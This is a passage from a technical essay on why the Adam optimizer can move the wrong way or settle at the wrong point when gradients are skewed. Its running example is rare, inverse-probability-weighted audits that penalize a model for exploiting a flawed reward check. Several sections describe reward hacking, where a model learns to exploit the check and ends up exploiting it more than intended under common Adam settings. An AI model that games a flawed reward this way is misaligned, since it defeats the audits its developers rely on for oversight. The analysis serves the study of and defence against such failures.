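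Before Adam rescales the gradients, audits contribute 0.01 × 199 = 1.99 to the average gradient and the flawed reward contributes −0.99. The audits therefore outweigh the flawed reward as long as Adam's multiplier for them is at least about half its multiplier for ordinary gradients. That ratio is just over half at β2 = 0.99 but only about a fifteenth at β2 = 0.95, where the flawed reward outweighs the audits.

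Momentum changes these figures very little at the usual settings. With β1 = 0.9, θ rises by about 0.27α per step at β2 = 0.95 and falls by about 0.005α at β2 = 0.99. The exception is β2 = 0, where θ falls by 0.79α per step with β1 = 0.9 instead of rising by 0.98α as it does without momentum. At this setting, an audit affects v for only one step but m for about ten, so Adam divides what is left of the audit's gradient in m by the √v of an ordinary step. This setting violates the condition β1 < √β2 and produces steps as long as 17α, so it isn't a practical remedy. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for cyclic problems, where a β1 close enough to 1 makes m nearly equal to the average gradient over the whole cycle, which removes most of the correlation.

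### How long the memory has to be

The average movement is close to zero when the memory length equals the average gap between audits, and there is a simple reason for this. Suppose that v equals V just after an audit, and write M for the memory length. After k more steps without an audit, v is about V·e^(−k/M), provided that the ordinary gradients' own contribution is still negligible. An ordinary step then raises θ by α/√V · e^(k/2M). The chance that no new audit has arrived by then is about e^(−pk). Summing over k gives the expected rise before the next audit:

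expected rise ≈ (α/√V) · 1/(p − 1/(2M))

The formula needs M to be above 1/(2p), half the average gap, because otherwise the sum doesn't converge and the ordinary contribution to v matters after all. The audit itself lowers θ by C·α/√V, and C is about (1 + δ)/p. The factor α/√V appears on both sides and cancels, so Adam moves the right way if

p·M > (1 + δ)/(2δ)

The left side is the average number of audits per memory length. In the running example δ is 1, so the memory has to cover more than one audit on average, which means it must be longer than 100 steps.

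The memory must be much longer when the trusted reward only narrowly outweighs the flawed one. If δ is 0.1, it must cover 5.5 audits, which at p = 0.01 means 550 steps. In Reddi and colleagues' random experiment, the gradients are 101 and −1 after dividing by 10, and δ is only 0.02. The memory would have to cover 25.5 audits, or 2,550 steps. Their β2 of 0.99 gave a memory of 100 steps, and even the default of 0.999 would have been too small. At a stationary point δ is zero, so no fixed β2 below 1 is large enough.

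Reddi and colleagues give their example as a reason to use a large β2, and the calculation supports them. It also shows that a safe value depends on the audit probability p. If a developer cuts p from 1% to 0.1% to save money and changes nothing else, Adam needs to average squared gradients over ten times as many steps. The β2 of 0.999 that worked before would then be at the break-even point.

Reddi and colleagues prove that for any constant ε added to the denominator, there is an example in which Adam still fails. A developer could choose ε, β1 and β2 to suit the gradients, but Reddi and colleagues point out that each parameter might need its own values.

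### The right direction at a twentieth of the speed

As β2 approaches 1, a single gradient has less and less influence on v, which settles at the mean square of the gradient. The correlation disappears, and the average step becomes

−α · E[g] / √E[g²]

where E stands for the average. To see how this depends on p, keep δ = 1, so that the weighted audit gradient is 2/p − 1. Then

E[g²] = (1 − p) + p·(2/p − 1)² = 4/p − 3

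The average gradient is 1 for every p, so Adam's speed is α/√(4/p − 3). When p is small, this is approximately α·√p/2, the earlier estimate. The speed is 0.16α at p = 0.1, 0.050α at p = 0.01 and 0.016α at p = 0.001.

This is slow, but it may suit a developer who pays for each audit. Cutting p by a factor of 100 makes the training run 10 times as long for the same movement but requires only a tenth as many audits.

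This slowdown is a problem because a parameter that has a steady gradient and isn't affected by the audits still moves by α at every step. Suppose one part of a model learns a task while another part learns to exploit the check. With p = 0.01, Adam trains the first part about 20 times as fast as it corrects the second. Raising α speeds up both by the same factor. Zhou and colleagues note that the correlation slows training even when the direction is right. In the running example with β2 = 0.999, this reduces the speed by only a further 8%.

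Adam also moves θ in the wrong direction at the start of training, which the long-run averages leave out. Until the first audit, every gradient is −1, the bias-corrected v is exactly 1, and θ rises by α at each step. The first audit comes at step 100 on average, after θ has risen by about 99α. At 0.046α per step, Adam needs more than 2,000 steps to undo this rise, whereas SGD would undo it with the first audit.

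### Random order and shrinking learning rates

Shuffling the data, as real training programs do, doesn't break the pattern in the cyclic examples. A large gradient raises v on its own step whenever it comes, so the correlation between the gradient and v doesn't depend on order. Heilman and Mohanty prove that drawing their three gradients at random, with the same frequencies as in the cycle, still sends x to the wrong end with probability 1.

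In the running example, Adam does worse when audits come at random than when they are evenly spaced. If an audit came every hundredth step, θ would rise by about 0.06α per step at β2 = 0.95, compared with 0.28α when audits are random. At β2 = 0.99 it would fall by 0.028α instead of 0.003α, and the break-even memory length would be about 40 steps instead of 100. Random gaps vary widely, and more than a fifth of them last longer than 148 steps. By then, v at β2 = 0.95 has lost most of the audit's contribution, so ordinary steps are nearly full length again. Most of the upward movement happens in these long gaps. A developer who can choose which steps to audit would therefore do better to space them evenly, as long as the choice of outputs within a step stays random.

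Shrinking the learning rate, the usual cure for noisy gradients, doesn't help Adam here because its average step points the wrong way. It works with SGD because smaller steps let the errors average out. In Adam's case, neighboring steps have almost equal learning rates, so shrinking the rate scales the good and bad steps almost equally and the sign of their sum stays the same. Reddi and colleagues' theorem for the cyclic case already uses a learning rate proportional to 1/√t. Heilman and Mohanty allow any schedule that falls smoothly to zero, as long as the learning rates add up to infinity. This condition lets an optimizer travel any distance, so here it guarantees that x eventually reaches the wrong end. With a schedule that shrank faster, x would still move the wrong way but stop before the end.

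### Sign descent

When β1, β2 and ε are all zero, Adam's step is α·g/√(g²), which is α times the sign of the gradient. This is called sign descent, or signSGD. The top row of the table shows this case, in which θ moves the wrong way by 0.98α per step.

Sign descent nevertheless has a convergence guarantee. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved one in *signSGD* for very large batches, with as many examples per step as there are steps in the run. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) later proved in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* that sign descent also converges with a batch of one, at the same rate as SGD up to constants. The second proof assumes that the noise in each parameter's gradient has a single peak and is symmetric around the mean.

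Symmetry matters because sign descent follows the sign of the majority of gradients. If the distribution is symmetric, half the gradients lie on each side of the mean, so when the mean is positive, at least half the gradients are positive too. The follow-up paper bounds the chance of a wrong sign using the ratio of the gradient's mean to its standard deviation. In the running example this ratio is about 0.05, which would put the chance at no more than 48.6%, but the noise isn't symmetric and the actual chance is 99%.

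Bernstein and colleagues were aware of this limit. They give their own example, in which the gradient is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, and note that Reddi and colleagues' examples also rely on noise with two peaks. They defend the assumption by arguing that real gradients average over many examples, which tends to make the noise bell-shaped. They measured the gradients of three randomly chosen weights in an image classifier, with 128 images per batch, at three points early in training. All the distributions were close to symmetric with a single peak. This is decent evidence about ordinary image training, but three weights is a small sample, and none of the losses were multiplied by 100.

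Inverse-probability weighting produces skewed noise because its rare, large corrections mostly have the same sign. Audits of a flawed check mainly lower rewards that were too high. The standard measure of skewness is zero for symmetric noise and 9.8 for a correction with audit probability p = 0.01. For small p it grows like 1/√p, so the noise from rarer audits is further from meeting the guarantee's conditions.

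Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, showed that a small skew in the gradients is enough to make sign descent move the wrong way on average. Their loss is x/4, and the gradient is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 otherwise, so its mean is 1/4. With learning rate γ, an SGD step lowers the loss by an average of γ/16, while a sign descent step raises it by an average of γ/8.

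Another of their examples has no noise at all. Two parameters, x₁ and x₂, start at (1, 1), and the loss is

ε·|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|

where ε is now a number between 0 and 1. The minimum is at (0, 0). Away from the line x₁ = x₂, the second term has the larger gradient and determines both signs, which are always opposite. Each step therefore raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount, and their sum stays at 2 forever. No schedule of learning rates can fix this, since every step is parallel to the same line. Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, error feedback, stores the part of each gradient that the step left out and adds it to the next one. Applied to an audit, it would carry the unused part of the 199 forward instead of discarding it.

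Averaging over a larger batch also helps, as the first signSGD theorem suggests. Suppose that each step averages over n responses, that the program audits each one separately with probability 1%, and that every response contributes −1 or +199 to the gradient. For n below 200, a single audit makes the batch's gradient positive. The chance of at least one audit passes 50% at n = 69, and from that size up, even sign descent lowers θ on average. With 256 responses, the gradient is positive only if there are at least two audits, which happens on about 73% of steps, and θ falls by about 0.45α per step on average. So a setting that fails badly with one response per step can work well with a few hundred. In practice the required batch will be larger, because only some responses exploit the check and the rest add noise.

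## Two-valued data and the point where Adam settles

In the running example, θ never settles because its gradients never change. If the gradient shrinks as a parameter approaches a good value, Adam can settle, but usually not exactly at the stationary point. When audits are rare, it can settle far from that point.

Estimating an average is the simplest problem of this kind. At each step the program draws a random number x, and the loss is (θ − x)². The gradient is 2·(θ − x), so the average gradient is zero when θ equals the mean of x. Random audits are an example of this problem if x is the penalty with inverse-probability weighting, meaning it is divided by the probability of an audit. Suppose every output deserves a penalty of 1 and the program audits one output per step with probability 1%. Then x is 100 on audited steps and 0 on the others, so its mean is 1 and θ should end up at 1.

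### The Adam vector field

Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, described Adam's long-run behavior with what they call the Adam vector field, the average direction in which Adam moves at a given parameter setting. To compute it, hold θ fixed, let m and v run until their starting values no longer matter, and average the resulting step:

```
f(θ) = −E[ m / (√v + ε) ]
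m = (1 − β1)·(g₀ + β1·g₁ + β1²·g₂ + …)
v = (1 − β2)·(g₀² + β2·g₁² + β2²·g₂² + …)
```

Here g₀, g₁, g₂, … are independent random gradients, all taken at the same θ. The same calculation for SGD gives minus the average gradient. For Adam it gives the average of a ratio. This average can be nonzero even where the average gradient is zero, because v is correlated with the gradient.

If Adam converges, it must converge to a zero of f. Once the learning rate is small, θ hardly moves over the steps that m and v average over, so both behave as if θ were fixed, and the random errors of many small steps largely cancel. If Adam converged to a point where f is not zero, θ would move by about α·f per step near that point, always in the same direction. Since the learning rates add up to infinity, θ would eventually leave, so Adam can't have converged there.

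Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026) state this as a general theorem in *Adam symmetry theorem*. It covers every β1 below √β2, every positive ε and any sufficiently smooth loss, convex or not, as long as the data are independent draws and the learning rates fall to zero gradually. The zeros of f depend on β1, β2, ε and the batch size, none of which affects the stationary points of the expected loss.

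Dereich and Jentzen proved that Adam converges on the averaging problem with bounded data if the batches are large enough. The distance between its limit and the true mean is at most a constant divided by the batch size.

### When Adam finds the mean

The Adam symmetry theorem gives the exact condition under which Adam reaches the minimizer when the loss is the squared distance between the parameters and a random data point that takes one of two values. It assumes that the draws are independent, that β1 is positive and below √β2, that ε is positive, and that the learning rates never increase and fall to zero neither too slowly nor too fast. Rates proportional to t^(−r), where t is the step number, qualify for any r between 0 and 1, but 1/t falls slightly too fast.

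Under these assumptions, Adam converges to the minimizer for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed. Data that vary between two values are symmetric only when both values are equally likely. Auditing exactly half of all outputs would satisfy this condition (x would be 0 or 2), but auditing 1% of them doesn't.

To see why biased data fail, shift the data so that the mean is 0. Let the common value be q and the rare one −P, with P larger than q. Since the mean is zero, each value multiplied by its probability has the same size, which we can call h. Now put θ at the mean and pick any one gradient that still contributes to m and v. Leaving out constant factors, write A for what all the other gradients contribute to v, and b for the weight of this gradient's square. On average, this gradient moves θ toward the common value by an amount proportional to

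h · [ 1/(√(A + b·q²) + ε) − 1/(√(A + b·P²) + ε) ]

The bracket is positive because P is larger than q. This holds for every gradient that still has weight in Adam's moving averages, so the contributions all have the same sign and can't cancel. The field at the mean therefore points toward the more common value, and the mean can't be Adam's limit. Dereich and colleagues prove this for batches of one, which is enough because the theorem requires convergence at every batch size.

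When the data are symmetric and Adam is at the mean, reflecting all the data about the mean reverses the sign of m and leaves v unchanged. Since the reflected data are just as likely as the originals, the average of m/(√v + ε) equals minus itself and must be zero. The harder part of the proof shows that everywhere else the field points back toward the mean, with a strength at least proportional to the distance. This half of the theorem doesn't require two-valued data, so Adam finds the mean of any bounded, symmetric distribution.

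### How far the limit moves

A second theorem bounds the error for a much larger class of problems. It assumes bounded data, a twice differentiable loss, and an expected loss that is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as steeply as some parabola in every direction. It also assumes that Adam's parameters stay bounded. For batches of n examples, the typical distance from the minimizer at step t is then at most

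C · (1 − β2)/n + C′ · √α_t

where α_t is the learning rate at that step. SGD has a bound of the same form without the first term. The second term vanishes as the learning rate does, but the first remains however long training lasts. It shrinks with larger batches and with β2 closer to 1. The factor 1 − β2 applies only above some fixed batch size, though, and for smaller batches the theorem guarantees only C/n.

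Dereich and colleagues argue that the extra term is often too small to notice. With n = 32 and β2 = 0.95, (1 − β2)/n is 1/640, and √α_t is larger than that until the learning rate α_t falls below about 2.4 millionths. They list β2 = 0.95 for pretraining GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3, with final learning rates of about 6 and 7 millionths. By this estimate, ordinary noise would outweigh the shift throughout both runs. But the comparison leaves out the constants C and C′, and C is large when the data are very skewed.

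We can estimate the shift from an approximation to the vector field that Dereich and Jentzen derive. Take β1 = 0 and ignore ε. A gradient g adds (1 − β2)·g² to v, and for β2 close to 1 this lowers the multiplier 1/√v by about (1 − β2)·g²/(2·v^(3/2)). Multiplying by g and averaging gives

average step ≈ −α · ( E[g]/√v − (1 − β2)·E[g³]/(2·v^(3/2)) )

where v is now close to its mean, E[g²]. The step is zero when

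E[g] ≈ (1 − β2)/2 · E[g³]/E[g²]

So Adam settles where the average gradient is proportional to the average cubed gradient, which measures skew, rather than where the average gradient is zero. The error in this approximation shrinks like (1 − β2)². With momentum, the right side is also multiplied by (1 − β1)/(1 − β1·β2), which is 0.92 for β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99. Averaging over a batch of n examples divides the skew term by n² and the mean square by n, so the shift falls like 1/n, which agrees with the bound.

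For the penalties of 0 or 100, the ratio of the third central moment to the variance is 98. Adam therefore settles about 49·(1 − β2)/n below the true mean of 1. With n = 32 and β2 = 0.95, that is about 0.08, or roughly 50 times the 1/640 in the comparison above. This shift is larger than the random scatter of θ at learning rates below about 0.007. The estimate by Dereich and colleagues may well be right for pretraining with fairly symmetric noise, but relying on it for rare audits would be a mistake.

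They also tested the theory in simulations of up to 600,000 steps. The data were −1 with probability 1/11 and 0.1 otherwise, which gives a mean of 0. β2 ranged from about 0.94 to 0.998, and for these settings the approximation predicts shifts from about 0.03 down to 0.001 toward the more common value, 0.1. Further runs varied the batch size from 1 to 6 and the degree of asymmetry. They conclude that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n and to 1 − β2, so a sharper analysis couldn't improve either rate. Other simulations used data from skewed bell curves. The symmetry theorem doesn't cover these, but the vector field still applies, so the problem isn't limited to two-valued data.

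### Penalties of 0 or 100

None of these papers works out the case of a rare audit, but with β1 = 0, negligible ε and one output per step we can solve it directly. An ordinary step has a gradient proportional to θ and an audited step has one proportional to θ − 100. At the resting point their average effects cancel:

0.99 · θ · A = 0.01 · (100 − θ) · B

Here A is the average of 1/√v on ordinary steps, and B is its average on audited steps. Both averages are taken over the random times of earlier audits. A and B also depend on θ, so we need to solve the equation numerically.

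| β2 (with β1 = 0) | Memory length | Audits per memory length | Resting point of θ | Average penalty that balances a pull of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | none is large enough |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| approaching 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 1 | 1 |

The top row is sign descent, which settles at the median of the data, which is 0 because 99% of the values are 0. Raising β2 moves the resting point from the median to the mean. At β2 = 0.95, Adam is still almost at the median. Adding momentum with β1 = 0.9 changes little. The resting point stays below 0.01 for β2 = 0.95, rises to about 0.53 for 0.99, and remains about 0.95 for 0.999.

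The error is roughly proportional to 1 − β2 for β2 = 0.999 and 0.99, as the approximation predicts. Between these two settings, 1 − β2 increases tenfold and the error rises from 0.049 to 0.48. This proportionality can't hold at β2 = 0.95, because θ would have to settle at about −1.5. Both possible gradients raise θ when it is below 0, so it can't settle there.

The break-even condition from the previous section gives almost the same numbers. When θ is below 1, the average gradient has size 1 − θ and an ordinary gradient has size θ, ignoring the common factor of 2, so δ is (1 − θ)/θ. Substituting this into p·M = (1 + δ)/(2δ), where M is the memory length, gives

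θ ≈ 1 − 1/(2·p·M)

This is 0.5 when there is one audit per memory length and 0.95 when there are ten. Below half an audit per memory length, the formula no longer applies and θ stays close to 0.

### An underweighted penalty

At these resting points, Adam gives an audited penalty too little weight, even after unlimited training. With β2 = 0.99, it settles as if each penalty were about half its actual size. A longer run with smaller learning rates only brings θ closer to the wrong value, whereas a longer run would eventually make up for slow learning.

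The last column of the table applies this to reward hacking. Suppose, as in the running example, that the flawed reward pulls a parameter toward exploitation with a gradient of −1 on every step, but that the penalty now grows as the model exploits the check more. SGD settles where the average penalty gradient is 1, which cancels the pull. When ε is negligible, Adam's direction depends only on the ratio of the two gradients, so the resting points in the table also give the average penalty at which Adam settles. With β2 = 0.99, exploitation increases until the average penalty is 1.9. If the penalty is proportional to the amount of exploitation, the model ends up exploiting the check nearly twice as much as intended. With β2 = 0.95, the average penalty would have to reach 400, which may be impossible if the penalty has a fixed maximum.

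A developer who sees exploitation level off in such a run could easily conclude that the penalty was too mild. Increasing it would work in the simple averaging problem, where doubling every penalty at β2 = 0.99 doubles the resting point of θ to 1.04, close to the intended 1. But the right factor depends on how skewed each parameter's gradient is, so in a model with many parameters no single factor will be right for all of them, and some may need no increase.

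### From averages to neural networks

Strong convexity is the assumption that neural networks most clearly violate. Dereich and colleagues say that the objectives in network training are almost never even convex. Strong convexity limits how far an error in the average gradient can move the resting point, because the gradient grows at least in proportion to the distance from the minimizer. In a network, the loss may be nearly flat in some directions, and a small error can move the parameters a long way. The theorem about Adam's limits needs no convexity, but it only narrows down where Adam can converge. It doesn't guarantee that Adam converges or that it ends up near a good stationary point. It also requires a smooth loss, which excludes networks with the popular ReLU activation function, whose graph has a corner.

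The error bound assumes that Adam's parameters stay bounded. They provably do when the loss is squared distance to bounded data and β1 is below √β2, but a network's parameters could in principle grow without limit.

Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, study Adam when every step uses the full dataset, so the gradient isn't random. For fully connected networks with very smooth activation functions, such as softplus and GeLU, they prove that every bounded run converges to a true stationary point if the learning rates shrink at a suitable rate. Division by √v is therefore harmless in the long run when the gradient isn't random. Wrong limits arise when that division is combined with skewed random gradients, which random audits produce even if the rest of the training data is always the same.

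All these results about where Adam settles also need learning rates that fall to zero. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen, 2024) again uses the squared distance to bounded random data, with batches of limited size. It proves that if the learning rates stay above some positive number, Adam's parameters don't converge to any point, not even to one that differs from run to run. The same is true of SGD, because each new batch moves the parameters by an amount that doesn't shrink.

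With a small constant learning rate α, θ instead fluctuates around the zero of the vector field. In the example with penalties of 0 or 100, β2 = 0.999 and one output per step, the standard deviation of θ is roughly √(5α), or about 0.07 for α = 0.001. That is enough to hide the difference between 0.95 and 1 at any single step. For α = 0.0001, the standard deviation is about 0.02, and the difference becomes visible.

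## A fixed dataset and the averaging Adam needs to converge

Reddi and colleagues fixed β1 and β2 first and then chose the problem. They showed that for any β1 and β2 with β1 below √β2, there is some problem on which Adam goes the wrong way. Developers usually work in the opposite order, starting with a dataset and then trying values of β1 and β2 until training goes well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) that this difference in order explains why Adam works in practice despite the counterexample. Zhang and colleagues extended the proof in 2026.

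Plain gradient descent has the same feature. For any fixed learning rate, some loss is steep enough to make gradient descent overshoot further at every step. But if a loss has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most L, any learning rate below 2/L works, so nobody gives up gradient descent because of the steep loss. The counterexample theorem applies to all of Adam's usual settings, including the β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.999 common for some image generators, yet all of these settings train well.

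This is a good defense of Adam as developers normally use it, but it is weaker for audits. A developer who takes β2 = 0.95 from a pretraining recipe and later cuts the audit probability to save money has fixed β2 before changing the problem, which is the same order as in the counterexample.

### The setting

Zhang and colleagues divide a fixed dataset into n mini-batches. Batch i has loss f_i, and the objective f is the average of the n losses. At each step the program picks one batch, either independently of earlier picks or in order from a shuffled list. If n = 100 and the gradient is +199 on one batch and −1 on each of the other 99, independent picks reproduce the running example exactly.

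Two of the assumptions are standard: f has a lower bound, and no gradient changes faster than some constant times the distance moved. The third limits how much the batches may disagree:

‖∇f₀‖² + ‖∇f₁‖² + … + ‖∇f_(n−1)‖² ≤ D1·‖∇f‖² + D0

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. D1 sets how much the limit on the batch gradients grows with the average gradient, and D0 is the limit when the average gradient is zero.

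In the running example, the squared gradients add up to 199² + 99 = 39,700 and the average gradient is 1, so the condition holds with D1 = 39,700 and D0 = 0. For other audit probabilities p, D1 is 4n² − 3n, where n = 1/p. In the example with penalties of 0 or 100, the average gradient is zero at the correct answer, θ = 1, but the batch gradients are 2 on 99 batches and −198 on one. No choice of D1 therefore allows D0 = 0, but the condition holds with D1 = 100 and D0 = 39,600.

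D0 can be zero only if every batch gradient is zero wherever the average gradient is. That is plausible for a network large enough to fit every training example. With audits, it would mean that the gradients from the check's reward and from the audit corrections both reach zero at the same point, perhaps because the model no longer exploits the check. If the two gradients are nonzero there and only cancel on average, D0 is positive.

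### Convergence when β2 is large

The convergence theorem for independent picks requires a learning rate proportional to 1/√t at step t, and

β1 < √β2 and β2 ≥ 1 − c·(1 − β1ⁿ)/n⁵

where c depends on other features of the problem, including D1 and the number of parameters. For shuffled batches the power is 5.5 instead of 5. After T steps, a measure of the smallest gradient so far is then at most

C·(log T)/√T + C′·s(β2)·√D0

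where s(β2) goes to zero as β2 approaches 1. The first term vanishes with longer training. If D0 is zero, nothing else is left and Adam gets arbitrarily close to a stationary point. If D0 is positive, the theorem only puts Adam in a neighborhood of the stationary points, however long training lasts. This agrees with the symmetry theorem, under which skewed data keep Adam away from the exact minimizer.

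Zhang and colleagues checked this on a one-parameter function with ten batches. At the minimum, the gradient is −20 on one batch and about +2.2 on each of the other nine. Even with shrinking learning rates, Adam stalled before the full gradient reached zero, though the gradient got closer to zero when β2 was larger.

The proof depends on making v predictable. v is a weighted average of past squared gradients, in which each of the n batches has an expected weight of 1/n. If batches are picked independently and v has a memory length of M steps, a batch's actual weight varies around 1/n with a relative standard deviation of about √(n/(2M)). When M is many times n, every batch's weight is close to 1/n, so 1/√v stays close to one over the square root of v's mean. Adam then divides all gradients by nearly the same number, and its average step points in the right direction.

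The proof is hard because 1/√v can become enormous when v is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues handle this by studying when the program picks each batch instead of how large its gradient is. Whether a batch is picked at a given step can be recorded as 0 or 1, so standard inequalities for bounded random quantities apply even if the gradients have no upper limit. The chance that some batch is badly underweighted is at most about n·exp(−M/(160n)), so this step needs a memory M only somewhat longer than a multiple of n. The fifth power comes from later steps, which add up worst-case errors. To deal with momentum, Zhang and colleagues track a combination of the current parameters and those n steps earlier, chosen so that older gradients largely cancel.

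The guarantee has little bearing on any actual run. Zhang and colleagues report that C grows like d⁴·n^4.5, where d is the number of parameters, and for a billion parameters d⁴ alone is 10³⁶. The theorem does show that Adam can converge without being redesigned, provided that β2 fits the problem.

### Divergence when β2 is small

To show that some lower limit on β2 is necessary, Zhang and colleagues adapt the counterexample so that it needs no artificial bounds on x. The gradients are

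```
one batch:            (1 + (n − 1)·a) · h(x)
the other n − 1:      −a · h(x)

h(x) = 1        if x ≥ −1
h(x) = x + 2    if x < −1
```

for some positive a. The average gradient is h(x)/n, so the minimum is at x = −2, where every batch gradient is zero. With n = 100 and a = 0.01, the gradients to the right of −1 are 1.99 and −0.01. This is the running example divided by 100, with a minimum added.

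The theorem covers every class of problems with n ≥ 3 and D1 ≥ 2n², which the running example satisfies. Each class contains a problem on which Adam diverges for a region of small β1 and β2. If x starts to the right of −1, it increases forever. If it starts far enough to the left of the minimum, it moves further left, and the gradients also grow without limit. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), which restates both theorems, notes that the divergence result also applies to sign descent.

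The proof covers a fairly small region of settings. For n = 100, a = 1 and β1 = 0, its conditions hold up to a β2 of about 0.89. Zhang and colleagues state that the region expands to cover all settings as n grows, but their printed conditions require β1 to be below √(1 − β2), which excludes the common pair β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. For this pair, Reddi and colleagues' theorem is still the proof that Adam can fail.

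Zhang and colleagues combine the two results in a phase diagram, with β1 on the horizontal axis and β2 on the vertical. In a strip along the top, Adam converges on every problem in the class, at least to a neighborhood. In the bottom left corner, where both settings are small, it diverges on at least one problem in the class, though a given dataset may still train well there. Neither theorem covers the area between these regions, but at least one boundary between convergence and divergence must cross it. Both proven regions shift upward as n increases.

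The break-even memory lengths found earlier for the running example fill much of this gap. They were about 100 steps for random audits and 40 for evenly spaced ones. Shuffling puts exactly one audit in each pass through the 100 batches, so consecutive audits are always less than 200 steps apart, and the same kind of calculation gives a break-even length of a little under 50 steps. Shuffling therefore helps here compared with random audits, even though the theorem for shuffled batches has the stricter threshold.

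### Experiments on images and text

Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers with every combination of β1 and β2 from 0 to 0.98 in steps of 0.02, for a total of 2,500 runs per dataset. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they used a network with one hidden layer of 16 units and one image per batch. For the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, they used a standard 18-layer network and 16 images per batch. On both datasets, nearly every β1 gave a low training loss when β2 was large. When both settings were small, the loss was about 1.4 times as high. On the artificial function, the error in the bad region was 70 times as high, according to the 2022 paper.

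The pattern matches the theory, but the numbers are far from its threshold. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so with one image per batch n⁵ is about 8 × 10²³. Yet a β2 of 0.98, the largest in the grid, was sufficient, though it averages over only about 50 steps. This is probably because no single image carries information that conflicts with the other 59,999. A loss 1.4 times as high is also a much milder failure than divergence. Audits are closer to the artificial function than MNIST is, because a few outputs have to outweigh all the rest.

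Zhang and colleagues reproduce a table from *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) that lists the best β2 for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The last two columns below follow from the first two.

| Batch size | Best β2 | Memory length in steps | Examples within one memory length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 128,000 |
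| 256 | 0.995 | 200 | 51,200 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 100 | 51,200 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 100 | 102,400 |
| 2,048 | 0.95 | 20 | 40,960 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 20 | 81,920 |
| 8,192 | 0.95 | 20 | 163,840 |
| 16,384 | 0.95 | 20 | 327,680 |

Between batch sizes of 64 and 4,096, the last column varies only by a factor of about three. Above 4,096, β2 stays at 0.95, possibly because the search went no lower. So the best memory seems to cover a roughly constant amount of data rather than a constant number of steps. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) turned this into a rule after a grid search on a model with 30 million parameters. The rule keeps β1 at 0.9 and sets β2 so that a squared gradient loses half its weight after a fixed number of tokens. Halving the batch size therefore changes β2 to its square root, for example from 0.95 to about 0.975.

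*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compared 216 rules for adjusting the settings of a 12-layer language model, in which Adam trained some of the parameters and another optimizer, Muon, trained the weight matrices. The best common rule changed Adam's β2 with the batch size and left β1 alone; changing β1 raised the loss substantially. *Refresh-Scaling the Memory of Balanced Adam* (2026) instead ties memory to the length of the run. It finds that Adam with β1 = β2 works robustly across vision and language tasks if the averages renew a fixed number of times during the useful part of training. Doubling the length of the run at the same batch size would therefore double the memory under the second rule but leave it unchanged under the first.

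None of these experiments contained audits. If the program audits each output with a fixed probability, the token rule keeps the average number of audits within one memory length constant when the batch size changes, because it keeps the number of outputs constant. That average still depends on the audit probability. A memory that covers 50,000 outputs contains 500 audits on average at a probability of 1%, but only 0.5 at 0.001%.

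### Why large batches don't settle the matter

Larger batches reduce the noise, but no batch size smaller than the full dataset guarantees that Adam converges. Wang and Klabjan (2026) proved this in *Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of Adam*. For every large enough N, they construct a problem with N examples on which Adam fails to converge from any starting point, even when each batch contains N − 1 of them.

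Their construction starts from a smooth, bowl-shaped loss whose gradient is

x/K + K⁴ with probability (1 + K)/(1 + K⁴), and x/K − 1 otherwise

for a large number K. The minimum is at x = −K². If K were 5, the gradient there would be 620 about 1% of the time and −6 otherwise, which is again a rare large gradient against many small ones.

A batch of N − 1 examples from a dataset of N leaves out one. At the minimum, all N gradients add up to zero, so the batch's average gradient is minus the omitted gradient, divided by N − 1. This noise is tiny, but it is just as skewed as the noise from single examples. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so when ε is negligible, the skew still pushes Adam away from the minimum on average.

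This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem. The batch gradients in Wang and Klabjan's problem don't vanish at the minimum, so D0 is positive and the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighborhood of the minimum. Wang and Klabjan prove that Adam doesn't reach the minimum, but they don't show how close it gets. By the approximation for two-valued data, the remaining average gradient shrinks in proportion to the noise, so it could be very small with N − 1 examples per batch. Wang and Klabjan also construct their problem for a given N, while Zhang and colleagues' theorem lets β2 depend on the problem. A developer with one dataset can therefore expect larger batches to help, but they don't guarantee exact convergence.

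### Proofs with other assumptions

Many convergence proofs for Adam assume that gradients never exceed some size G, and they give bounds proportional to 1/ε, which are too weak to be useful at the default ε of 10⁻⁸. Zhang and colleagues object that assuming a limit on the gradients removes the problem in advance, since the gradients then can't diverge and Adam's multiplier always lies between α/(G + ε) and α/ε. Li, Jadbabaie and Rakhlin (2023), in *Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions*, prove that the gradients stay bounded instead of assuming it, and they place no condition on β2. But they require 1 − β1 and the learning rate to shrink with ε and with the square of the target accuracy. For noise as large as in the running example, a target gradient of 0.1 and the default ε, 1 − β1 must be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, up to a constant, so the first moment would average over more than 10¹⁷ steps.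 With so much averaging, m is almost exactly the true gradient, so its correlation with v no longer matters.

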